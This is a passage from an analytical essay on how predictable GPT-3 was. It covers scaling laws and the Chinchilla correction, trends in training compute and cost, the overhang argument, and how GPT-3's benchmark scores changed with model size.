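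A reader in early 2020 therefore could not have been sure that the trend would hold up to the scale of GPT-3. At the low end of the range, the trend would have broken down at about 1,000 petaflop/s-days, before GPT-3's training was a third complete. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might be where Transformers had extracted all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of how unpredictable language is. GPT-3's loss was close to that figure.

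GPT-3's results showed no such levelling off. Henighan and colleagues tried to use those results to estimate how much of language is unpredictable, but the curve did not bend enough to give a meaningful answer. For images and video, they could fit a minimum loss, and loss followed a power law plus that constant.

### The 2022 correction

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found a mistake in the scaling laws' advice about data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models could not make good use of the data and larger ones were trained on too little of it. They then traced how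 the best size changed as the budget grew.

All three methods gave similar answers. The best model size grew roughly as the square root of compute, and so did the best amount of data:

| | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as | Change for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | Model 5.4 times larger, data 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | about C^0.50 | about C^0.50 | Both about 3.2 times |

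By this standard, GPT-3 was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters should train on about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 used. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had 1.7. For GPT-3's compute, the rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens.

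Hoffmann and colleagues tested their claim by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of compute as had been used to train the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also scored 77.4% on LAMBADA without examples, slightly above GPT-3's 76.2%, with less than half as many parameters. A smaller model also needs less compute to run after training.

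Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' different answer to the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for all their runs, so the learning rate was still high when they measured a model partway through, which made short training look worse than it was.

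Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the gap. They reproduced the original result on two datasets, then made one correction at a time and recalculated the exponent for the best model size.

| Training set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
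| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Instead, keep the learning rate constant and tune the training settings for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The copy starts from 0.86 and 0.84 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88. They reached 0.73 by adjusting for batch size.)

The last layer turns a model's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute count, which understated compute by about 10% in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. They also gave every model the same warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, and it was so long that small models needed extra tokens to get through it. Their large batches also left small models with only a few hundred adjustments to their parameters. All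 three problems were worst for the smallest models, so they changed the slope of the fitted line.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They used DeepMind's equation for loss to simulate models in the size range that OpenAI had studied, and counted parameters without the embeddings. The exponent for how the best model size grows with compute was 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They attribute most of the disagreement between OpenAI and DeepMind to this way of counting parameters, combined with the small size of OpenAI's models.

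In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed that the third of DeepMind's three methods from 2022 used badly fitted constants, and that correcting them brought it into better agreement with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) then tested how much various changes to the analysis would alter the 2022 conclusion, and found it robust.

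### Why the loss forecast survived

It may seem odd that the 2020 equations could be wrong about the best way to spend compute and still predict GPT-3's loss. One reason is that loss changes very little near the best model size. With the corrected constants, the DeepMind equation can compare GPT-3 with a model of the best size for the same compute:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
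| GPT-3's split | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.01 nats |
| Best split | 53 billion | 990 billion | 1.99 nats |

These losses can't be compared with the 1.76 above, because DeepMind used different text and split it into tokens differently. They can be compared with each other, and they differ by only about 0.02 nats, or about 0.04 with DeepMind's original constants. The advice could therefore be wrong by a large number of parameters and tokens, and the error would barely show on a chart of loss.

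With the corrected constants, a model of the best size could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute. Pearce and Song write that other developers followed the advice too, which led to "vast amounts of compute" being used inefficiently.

Pearce and Song give another reason why the loss curve held up. Kaplan and colleagues used a pure power law, while the DeepMind equation adds a constant for the loss that no model can remove. At the model sizes studied in 2020, and when embedding parameters are not counted, a pure power law fits data simulated from the DeepMind equation well. The two equations diverge only at larger scales, where the pure power law keeps falling toward zero and the DeepMind equation levels off near its constant.

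The 2020 compute equation accurately forecast the loss OpenAI would get by scaling up its existing recipe. The 2022 correction showed that this was not the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, because a better split between model size and data would have given a slightly lower one. The correction also removes most of the contradiction that had pointed to a breakdown near GPT-3's scale. If data grows as the square root of compute, then under the data equation, loss can fall with an exponent of about 0.048, almost as fast as the compute equation predicts.

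### What the January paper implied about few-shot learning

Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether models could learn tasks from examples in a prompt, but an appendix to their paper reports a related measurement. They calculated the loss separately for each position in the models' 1,024-token context. Later positions give a model more to go on, since it predicts the 10th token from only nine earlier ones and the 500th from 499.

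Loss also fell roughly as a power law with a token's position in the context. Larger models did better at every position except the first, where there is almost no context to predict from. Their loss also fell more quickly over the early tokens, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a sign that larger models detect patterns from less text. LSTMs, an older type of network, matched Transformers on early tokens but fell behind on later ones.

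If the task is simply to predict the next token, this is in-context learning. The chart resembles the ones that Brown and colleagues later drew, which used the number of examples in the prompt instead of the position in the text. They found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as models grew, as one would expect if larger models make better use of the text they are given.

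But the average loss at a position combines many kinds of improvement. Once a news story has named a senator, the name is easier to predict the next time, and the topic, the writer's style and the page layout also become clearer. A model could get better at using all of these and still be unable to work out from three pairs of words that it should translate the next word. Henighan and colleagues found a similar decline in loss from frame to frame in video, so the pattern is not specific to text that demonstrates a task. The appendix gave a reason to expect larger models to benefit more from examples, but no way to calculate how much more or on which tasks.

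In the paper's discussion section, Kaplan and colleagues said it would be important to find out whether lower loss led to better results on language tasks. They used the phrase "more is different" and warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to an economy, whose total output can grow steadily without showing which technologies are behind the growth.

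Four months before GPT-3, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" warned that new abilities might appear without any bend in its curves, so it is hard to argue that GPT-3's abilities contradicted the scaling laws. But the warning did not predict few-shot learning. It named no ability or model size, and it would have been just as true if GPT-3 had done nothing new.

The January equations answered only one of the four questions about GPT-3, the one about loss. They contain no term for a test score, so converting 1.76 nats into a percentage on any benchmark would have required a second relationship that nobody had yet measured. The paper addressed the kind of ability with a suggestive chart and a general warning. The equations also could not give a date, because they take the amount of compute as given.

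## Early 2020: a large jump in training compute and spending

The scaling laws don't predict how much developers will spend, so forecasters have to estimate that separately. According to one common account of GPT-3, the only break with the past was that OpenAI spent far more than anyone had before, while the added compute reduced loss by as much as the January equations predicted. The match between predicted and actual loss supports the claim about compute. Whether the spending was such a large jump depends on which earlier systems one compares with GPT-3.

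### GPT-3 beside earlier systems

GPT-3's training compute, as calculated above, was about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs from the research group Epoch AI, lists 3.14 × 10^23, taken from the GPT-3 paper. Most figures for earlier systems are less certain because their developers published less.

| System | Released | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3's compute as a multiple |
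|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (plays Go) | October 2017 | 46 million | 1.6 to 3.4 × 10^23 | 0.9 to 2 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 2 × 10^21 | about 170 |
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 8 billion | under 10^23 | more than 3 |
| T5 | 2019 | 11 billion | under 10^23 | more than 3 |
| OpenAI Five (plays the video game Dota 2) | December 2019 | | 6.7 × 10^22 | 4.7 |
| Meena (chatbot) | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | 1.1 to 1.8 × 10^23 | 1.7 to 2.8 |
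| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | 17 billion | under 10^23 | more than 3 |

The GPT-2 row is a rough estimate because OpenAI did not say how many passes GPT-2 made through its 40 gigabytes of training text. That text is about 10 billion tokens, so each pass takes about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. The table assumes 20 passes. With 10 passes, GPT-3's training compute would be about 350 times GPT-2's.

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found only two systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP before 2020, both Go programs from DeepMind, and two more in 2020, Google's Meena and then GPT-3. Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG are not among them, so each used at most 10^23 FLOP. They could have used far less, in which case GPT-3's lead over them was much more than threefold.

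In parameters, GPT-3 stands out clearly. Brown and colleagues list the sizes of notable language models from 2018 on: 100 million, 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion. The step to 175 billion was the largest in the series, and it came less than four months after Turing-NLG. (The comparison leaves out sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token.)

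AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, which makes this step look smaller. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that language models began doubling in size every 4 to 8 months at some point between 2016 and 2018. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 13 to 27 months. GPT-3 was therefore about 10 to 23 months early, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. This estimate slightly understates how early GPT-3 was, because the finding covers models up to 2021, including GPT-3 itself.

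Before GPT-3, the language model trained with the most compute was Google's Meena, from four months earlier. GPT-3 was 67 times as large but used at most three times the compute. Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, but Google trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. The scaling laws imply that training such a small model for so long was wasteful.

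GPT-3 may not have been a jump in training compute at all compared with AlphaGo Zero. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay first published in 2020, the independent writer Gwern noted that GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days were only twice OpenAI's estimate of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's table lists AlphaGo Zero at 3.41 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3. The training was different in kind, because AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own data by playing 29 million games against itself. But the comparison shows that a company had paid for computation on this scale in a single project two and a half years before GPT-3.

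The ranking of GPT-3 against the largest game-playing systems depends on compute estimates that can be badly wrong. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, put AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A reader replied that this estimate confused chips with the boards that hold them and that the right figure was 6 × 10^22. An earlier calculation had given 2.4 × 10^24, nearly eight times GPT-3's compute, apparently because its author misread how long each of 600 competing versions of the program had trained.

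### OpenAI's 2018 trend and later estimates

In May 2018, two years before GPT-3, OpenAI published a trend that implied much larger training runs. The analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute of well-known systems since 2012. Where possible, it counted the operations in a network and multiplied by the number of training examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually a third of the chips' top speed. OpenAI aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three.

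Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, training compute rose about 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI attributed this mostly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and less to better chips. It thought the trend could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough.

GPT-3 used twice as much compute as OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero. On this trend, a run of that size would have appeared in early 2018, more than two years before GPT-3. By May 2020, the same growth would have produced a run with about 600 times AlphaGo Zero's compute.

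AlphaGo Zero is a high starting point because it used far more compute than most systems of its time. Lyzhov instead compared later runs with OpenAI's fitted line and still found a large shortfall. A run in April 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute to be on the line. The compute used in the largest runs had less than doubled since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years.

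Sevilla and colleagues offered an explanation for both the fast growth and the apparent stall. They collected 123 systems and split the recent ones into two groups. Ordinary systems doubled in compute about every 6 months throughout the 2010s. A small group of very large systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, began two to three orders of magnitude higher and doubled about every 10 months. The AlphaGo programs would have been at the top end of a single line fitted to both groups in 2018, so they made growth up to then look very steep and the next few years look flat.

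The two groups give very different answers about GPT-3:

- **Very large systems.** The fitted line reaches about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. GPT-3 was about 1.5 times higher, which is five or six months of progress.
- **Ordinary systems.** The line reaches a little under 2 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 was well over 100 times higher, or about three and a half years ahead.

Sevilla and colleagues sorted systems into the two groups partly by intuition and said they were not confident in the distinction. The trend line for very large systems is based on only 16 of them, including GPT-3. If the distinction is sound, training budgets jumped with AlphaGo, more than four years before GPT-3, and the change in 2020 was that OpenAI spent as much on a language model as DeepMind had already spent on Go.

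GPT-3 was still a large step for OpenAI. It used nearly five times the compute of OpenAI Five, which the company had described in a paper five months earlier.

A forecaster using the 2018 trend would have expected a training run of GPT-3's size well before mid-2020, but could not have predicted from it that the system would be a language model. Someone who looked only at the sizes of earlier language models would have expected 175 billion parameters a year or two later than GPT-3 appeared.

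### What the run cost

OpenAI did not publish the cost of training GPT-3. Gwern put it at about $5 million and Lyzhov at between $5 million and $12 million. The lower figure goes back to a simple calculation about the V100, the Nvidia chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. It assumes that a V100 costs $10,000, lasts a year and performs 30 trillion operations a second:

```
cost per chip per day        = $10,000 / 365 ≈ $27
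petaflop/s per chip          = 0.03
cost per petaflop/s-day      = $27 / 0.03 ≈ $900
cost of 3,640 petaflop/s-days ≈ $3.3 million
```

This is somewhat below $5 million but of the same order. Each assumption could change the answer substantially. The calculation ignores the V100's special circuits, which can make this kind of arithmetic much faster. A chip that lasted three years would cost a third as much per day. On the other hand, cloud-computing customers pay a large markup over the price of the hardware. The estimates also cover only computing. One guess from July 2020 added $10 million for OpenAI's staff salaries, which would make labour the larger expense.

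Compute then became cheaper. Rahman and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. A run of GPT-3's size would have cost about three times that.

The number of chips grew more sharply than the amount of arithmetic. In 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Epoch AI's table of the chips used for notable models lists 10,000 V100s for GPT-3, which would have cost $100 million at $10,000 each. At the speed assumed above, that many chips could have finished the training in 12 days. The purchase price is therefore a poor guide to the cost of this one run, but it shows that someone had invested much more in AI hardware than OpenAI had known anyone to invest two years before.

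### The overhang argument

In July 2020, the researcher Andy Jones argued that if GPT-3 cost $5 million, companies with billions to spend could have built a much larger model. He called this situation an overhang. In an overhang, people have had the means to build a very powerful AI system for some time but have not done so, because nobody realised it was possible. When somebody finally tries, the result is far more capable than people expected.

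Jones pointed out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and a similar sum on capital equipment, so spending $1 billion on a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 was plausible. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, a self-driving car company that was much further from a product. Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times its size within months.

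Jones also went through the things that might prevent this:

- **Diminishing returns.** The predicted breakdown of the scaling laws lay not far beyond GPT-3's compute. This was the most serious obstacle in the list, because it would have made further spending pointless long before the money ran out.
- **Text.** A model with 1,000 times the compute might need 10 trillion tokens. Jones thought that the world's 130 million books alone held more than that.
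- **Chips.** GPT-3 needed about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. Several companies training models 100 times larger could have used up the supply.
- **Networking.** Connecting 500,000 chips is much harder than connecting 500, and Jones was unsure how much this mattered.

Epoch AI's estimates show what happened next.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
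|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,600 |

The hundredfold increase took about three and a half years. The exact date is uncertain because OpenAI and Google did not disclose their compute. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% range for GPT-4 of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 26 to 140 times GPT-3, so GPT-4 may have been the first model to pass 100 times. Either way, Jones was wrong about the timing, and said so nine months after making the argument. By then, Jones thought a hundredfold increase within 18 months was very unlikely, and blamed the difficulty of persuading the people who controlled the budgets.

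Jones was right that much larger runs were within reach of big companies, and that the breakdown in the scaling laws would not stop them. But an overhang is supposed to end suddenly, and the compute of the largest runs instead grew steadily from GPT-3 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, doubling about every six months. This matches the fourfold yearly growth that Rahman and colleagues describe for leading models. Companies needed to be convinced at each step and needed time to obtain the chips. Epoch AI lists 25,000 chips for GPT-4 and 57,000 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, all newer and faster than those used for GPT-3.

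Companies that could afford a much larger model also needed a reason to train one. Lyzhov estimated that a run 100 times GPT-3's size would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2021. A reader replied that research budgets are finite, and that a single model at that price has to bring in revenue or let researchers answer a question they couldn't answer with smaller ones. In 2020, GPT-3 had only just given companies evidence that a larger model might do either.

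### Whether a jump in spending counts as a discontinuity

People who study technological discontinuities disagree about what they would call it if GPT-3 was well ahead of the trend for language models entirely because of the money spent on it. The disagreement came up in an online discussion of how often technologies jump ahead of their past trends, after one participant suggested that GPT-3 was perhaps a discontinuity for language models.

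An opponent of that suggestion argued that GPT-3 was close to a textbook case of continuous progress, because OpenAI had put more resources into a method with known returns and got the predicted result. If anything jumped, it was investment, as with AlphaGo. A technological jump, in which a new idea suddenly makes each dollar go much further, might come unexpectedly. A jump in investment is easier to monitor and limit, because nobody can spend a trillion dollars in secret.

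A defender of the broader usage replied that the cause of a jump should not matter. On this view, whether progress in perplexity was continuous depends on how far GPT-3 lowered the best perplexity achieved and how long that took, not on whether a scaling law existed or what the researchers believed. Several of the discontinuities that AI Impacts found in the history of technology also came from sudden investment. The defender added that a model could be on trend in perplexity but far ahead in reasoning, common sense or writing code, any of which could matter strategically.

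The defender has the better case on the definition alone. AI Impacts compares an advance with the past trend in some measure, regardless of what produced it. The Great Eastern was a very large ship for its time, whether its builders had a new idea or just used more iron. Similarly, people who have to live with a new capability get no more warning if it came from a larger budget than if it came from a new idea.

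Separating returns from spending is still useful for forecasting. A forecaster who knows the returns can predict what a given sum will buy, as the January equations made possible for loss, and then needs to predict only the spending. But this works only for measures whose returns are known, and in May 2020 the returns for test scores were not. The opponent accepted this limit and claimed continuity only for perplexity. The defender agreed that GPT-3 was probably not a discontinuity on any measure of strategic importance, because it continued the trend of the earlier GPT models, including their rising budgets.

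They therefore disagreed less about GPT-3 than about what might come later. The opponent argued that even an extreme jump in investment would amount to only a few years of progress. A secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might cost $1 trillion, ten thousand times the cost of the largest projects of the time, which was about $100 million. At the pace of OpenAI's 2018 trend, that increase equals slightly under four years of growth.

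This calculation relies on a doubling time of 3.4 months, but the largest runs were no longer growing that fast. With a longer doubling time, the same increase equals more years of growth. At the 10-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for very large systems, it equals 11 years and would pass AI Impacts' ten-year mark. At the six-month doubling time of the years after GPT-3, it equals between six and seven years.

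## May 2020: smooth averages and sudden jumps in GPT-3's test scores

Both sides of that dispute accepted that a predictable loss left open whether GPT-3's test scores were predictable too. The GPT-3 paper reports scores on dozens of tests for GPT-3 and seven smaller models, so readers can investigate this by looking at how each score changed with model size.

### Eight models and three kinds of prompt

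Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Only the largest is GPT-3. All eight have nearly the same design as GPT-2 and were trained on 300 billion tokens, so differences between their scores come almost entirely from size.

The team ran each model on each test with no examples in the prompt, with one, and with several. For the few-shot version, they drew usually 10 to 100 examples at random from the test's training set. The word puzzles used 100 examples, translation 64, arithmetic 50, and the reading test CoQA only 5. More examples usually improved scores, but not always, so where a separate development set existed, the team tried a few different numbers of examples on it and used the best one for the final test.

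The paper's hypothesis was that in-context learning improves with scale as strongly as loss did. If so, few-shot scores should rise faster than zero-shot scores as models grow. The paper's list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with having "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains", and Alec Radford with having first demonstrated few-shot learning in language models. OpenAI therefore knew of the ability before GPT-3 and expected some improvement, but the list does not specify how much or on which tasks.

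### The average over 42 tests

The paper's best-known chart plots average accuracy on 42 tests against model size, with one line for each of the three prompt settings. The zero-shot line rises steadily, and the few-shot line rises faster. Brown and colleagues warn that the average gives only a rough sense of the results and is not a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

The paper's appendix lists 41 tests scored by accuracy. Averaging them gives a similar picture:

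| Parameters | Zero-shot average | Few-shot average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 23.3% | 25.1% | 1.8 points |
| 1.3 billion | 28.9% | 33.1% | 4.2 points |
| 13 billion | 33.9% | 43.1% | 9.2 points |
| 175 billion | 42.4% | 57.2% | 14.8 points |

The gap widens, as the hypothesis predicted, but the average depends heavily on which tests the team included. Ten of the 41 are arithmetic tests that the team wrote itself, and they account for 61% of the few-shot gain between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They also make few-shot gains seem to accelerate as models grow. Without them, the few-shot averages are 33.0%, 43.2%, 52.4% and 59.7%, and the gains shrink from one row to the next, even though the last row involves the largest increase in size.

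Part of the gap also comes from answer format. On WiC, a yes-or-no test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, all eight models scored 0% zero-shot. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were probably not answering in a form the scoring accepted. This adds more than a point to the gap at every size, but it does not explain why the gap widens, because it affects all the models about equally.

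### Scores as examples are added

Brown and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of examples in the prompt, with one curve per model. They call these in-context learning curves. Their main illustration is a puzzle in which the model must recover a word after a program has put a random space or punctuation mark between its letters, turning "succession" into "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The curves are steeper for larger models:

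| Parameters | No examples | 1 example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.0% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.4% | 3.5% | 11.0% |
| 13 billion | 0.9% | 6.6% | 27.3% |
| 175 billion | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |

A single example raised GPT-3's score by more percentage points than 100 examples raised the 13-billion-parameter model's. But the smaller model gained more in proportion, because it started so close to zero. With 100 examples, its score was multiplied by about 30 and GPT-3's by 8.

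On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per test to beat a version of Google's BERT fine-tuned on 125,000 labelled examples. That comparison is slightly loose, because GPT-3's scores come from the development set and BERT's from the test set. On the test set, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per test, BERT scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

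Examples did not help on every test. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-3 scored 51.4% with no examples and 51.5% with 50. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, every model did worse with one example than with none. Brown and colleagues, who presented LAMBADA in a fill-in-the-blank format, suggest that models need several examples to recognise that format.

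The word puzzles are the paper's best evidence that a model can pick up a task from its prompt. There are five, each with 10,000 common English words that a program had altered. GPT-3's scores were:

| Change to the word | Example | No examples | 1 example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters inserted | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Inner letters scrambled, first two and last two fixed | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
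| Letters moved from the end to the front | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Inner letters scrambled, first and last fixed | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Letters reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Web pages probably contain few puzzles of this kind, although Brown and colleagues say they cannot be certain. The puzzles are also hard for a language model because it processes tokens, not letters. A token averages about 0.7 of a word, so the model has to work out how the pieces are spelled. Because GPT-3 could rarely solve the puzzles without examples, the team concluded that it "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time".

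The prompts weaken this conclusion somewhat. All five puzzles came with the same instruction, to unscramble the letters into a word. That instruction is misleading for the puzzle with inserted characters, because the letters are already in the right order. A person given only that instruction might also look for an anagram. So some of the rise from 8.3% to 67.2% must come from the examples showing what the puzzle was.

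GPT-3 got fewer than one in 200 reversed words right, even with a hundred examples that made the rule obvious. So the examples helped only on tasks GPT-3 could do at least some of the time. Researchers spent the next six years studying whether a model learns a task from examples or only uses them to identify one it can already do.

### Tests with steady gains

The following few-shot scores, for seven of the eight models, show how differently the tests responded to model size.

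| Test | 125M | 350M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, % | 7.0 | 16.3 | 32.1 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| French to English, BLEU | 5.0 | 25.5 | 31.1 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| SuperGLUE, average score | 50.2 | 56.2 | 60.0 | 64.3 | 63.6 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| Two-digit addition, % | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition, % | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
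| RTE, % (guessing: about 50) | 52.3 | 48.4 | 50.9 | 56.3 | 49.5 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| ANLI round 3, % (guessing: about 33) | 35.0 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 32.7 | 33.9 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| WiC, % (guessing: 50) | 49.8 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Reversed words, % | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, rose with model size along one of the smoothest curves. GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. Its one-shot score matched that of the best fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents, though GPT-3 had none to consult. Brown and colleagues suggest that scores rose smoothly because larger models store more facts in their parameters. Extending the few-shot trend from the smaller models would, if anything, have overestimated GPT-3's score, because the gains slowed at the largest sizes.

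Few-shot translation also improved with each increase in model size. Brown and colleagues describe translation as improving smoothly in all three settings, but the zero-shot scores in their appendix are uneven. From French to English, the score rose from 3.1 BLEU at 1.3 billion parameters to 20.6 at 2.7 billion, then fell to 15.1 at 6.7 billion. The 1.3-billion-parameter model could already translate, since a single example raised its score to 26.3. The jump at 2.7 billion parameters apparently came from a change in how models responded when asked to translate without an example. A zero-shot score can therefore jump well after the underlying ability has appeared.

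SuperGLUE's average also rises fairly steadily, but scores on its individual tests are noisy. One of the eight tests, CB, has only 56 questions in its development set, so each question is worth nearly two points. CB scores fall from 69.6% at 1.3 billion parameters to 60.7% at 6.7 billion, then rise to 82.1% for GPT-3. The earlier ups and downs are nearly as large as the jump at the largest size, so CB alone is weak evidence of a breakthrough there.

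News writing also improved gradually. The team gave each model three news articles and the headline of a fourth, which the model had to write. About 80 Americans per model judged whether articles of around 200 words came from a person or a machine. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, 61% at 350 million parameters, 62% at 1.3 billion, 55% at 13 billion and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. On this measure, GPT-3's stories were only slightly harder to detect than a much smaller model's, though they impressed many readers. The test can't measure further improvement once readers are reduced to guessing.

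### Arithmetic and other jumps

The ten arithmetic tests each had 2,000 randomly generated problems, such as "What is 98 plus 45?", and the model had to produce the exact answer. The largest jumps in the paper came on three-digit problems. In addition, six models scored below 1%, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8.4%, and GPT-3 scored 80.4% (80.2% in the paper's main text). Subtraction rose even more over the last step, from 9.2% to 94.2%. Four-digit addition rose from 0.4% to 25.5%, and five-digit addition from almost nothing to 9.3%. (Whether all-or-nothing scoring creates such jumps became a major dispute later.)

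Two-digit addition jumped earlier, from 11.9% at 6.7 billion parameters to 55.5% at 13 billion, less than a doubling in size. Two-digit subtraction rose from 13.6% to 52.4% over the same step. With one example instead of 50, two-digit addition rose even more, from 19.6% to 73.0%. These are the most convincing jumps in the paper, because the two models are so close in size.

The smaller models' scores could also be used to estimate how larger ones would do. The 13-billion-parameter model did about as well at three-digit addition as the 2.7-billion-parameter model did at two-digit addition. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model, which is about five times larger, scored 55.5%. If three-digit addition followed the same path, it would reach a similar score at around 60 billion parameters and a higher one at 175 billion. A straight line through the last two three-digit scores, plotted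 against the logarithm of model size, predicts only about 38% at 175 billion. The comparison with two-digit addition predicts better, but choosing it now involves hindsight, and it works only for a skill with an easier version that improves at smaller model sizes. It would not have helped predict when two-digit addition itself would start improving sharply.

The two inference tests, RTE and ANLI, are weaker examples of a sudden jump. In both, the model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it. Brown and colleagues write that on RTE only GPT-3 did convincingly better than random, which they put at 56%. But in the appendix, the 13-billion-parameter model scores 62.8% with no examples, nearly the same as GPT-3's 63.5%. With 277 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so the smaller model's score is more than two standard errors above 56%. GPT-3 scored clearly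 higher than the smaller model only when the prompt contained examples.

ANLI's three sets of questions were written to defeat existing language models, and the seven smaller models all did little better than guessing. GPT-3 scored 40.2% on the third set, almost halfway from chance to the best fine-tuned system's 48.3%. Brown and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the result is probably not luck. But it is a small sign of progress, because the three sets are closely related and GPT-3 scored only 36.8% on the first and 34.0% on the second. Even on the third, it clearly beat guessing in only one of three settings, when it was given 50 examples.

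### The gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters

Each of the seven smaller models is between 1.7 and 2.9 times as large as the one before it. GPT-3 is 13.6 times as large as the 13-billion-parameter model before it. That gap is nearly four doublings, more than a third of the whole range on a logarithmic scale. A score that rose by the same amount with every doubling would therefore rise a lot between the last two models, which could look like a jump to someone comparing only those two.

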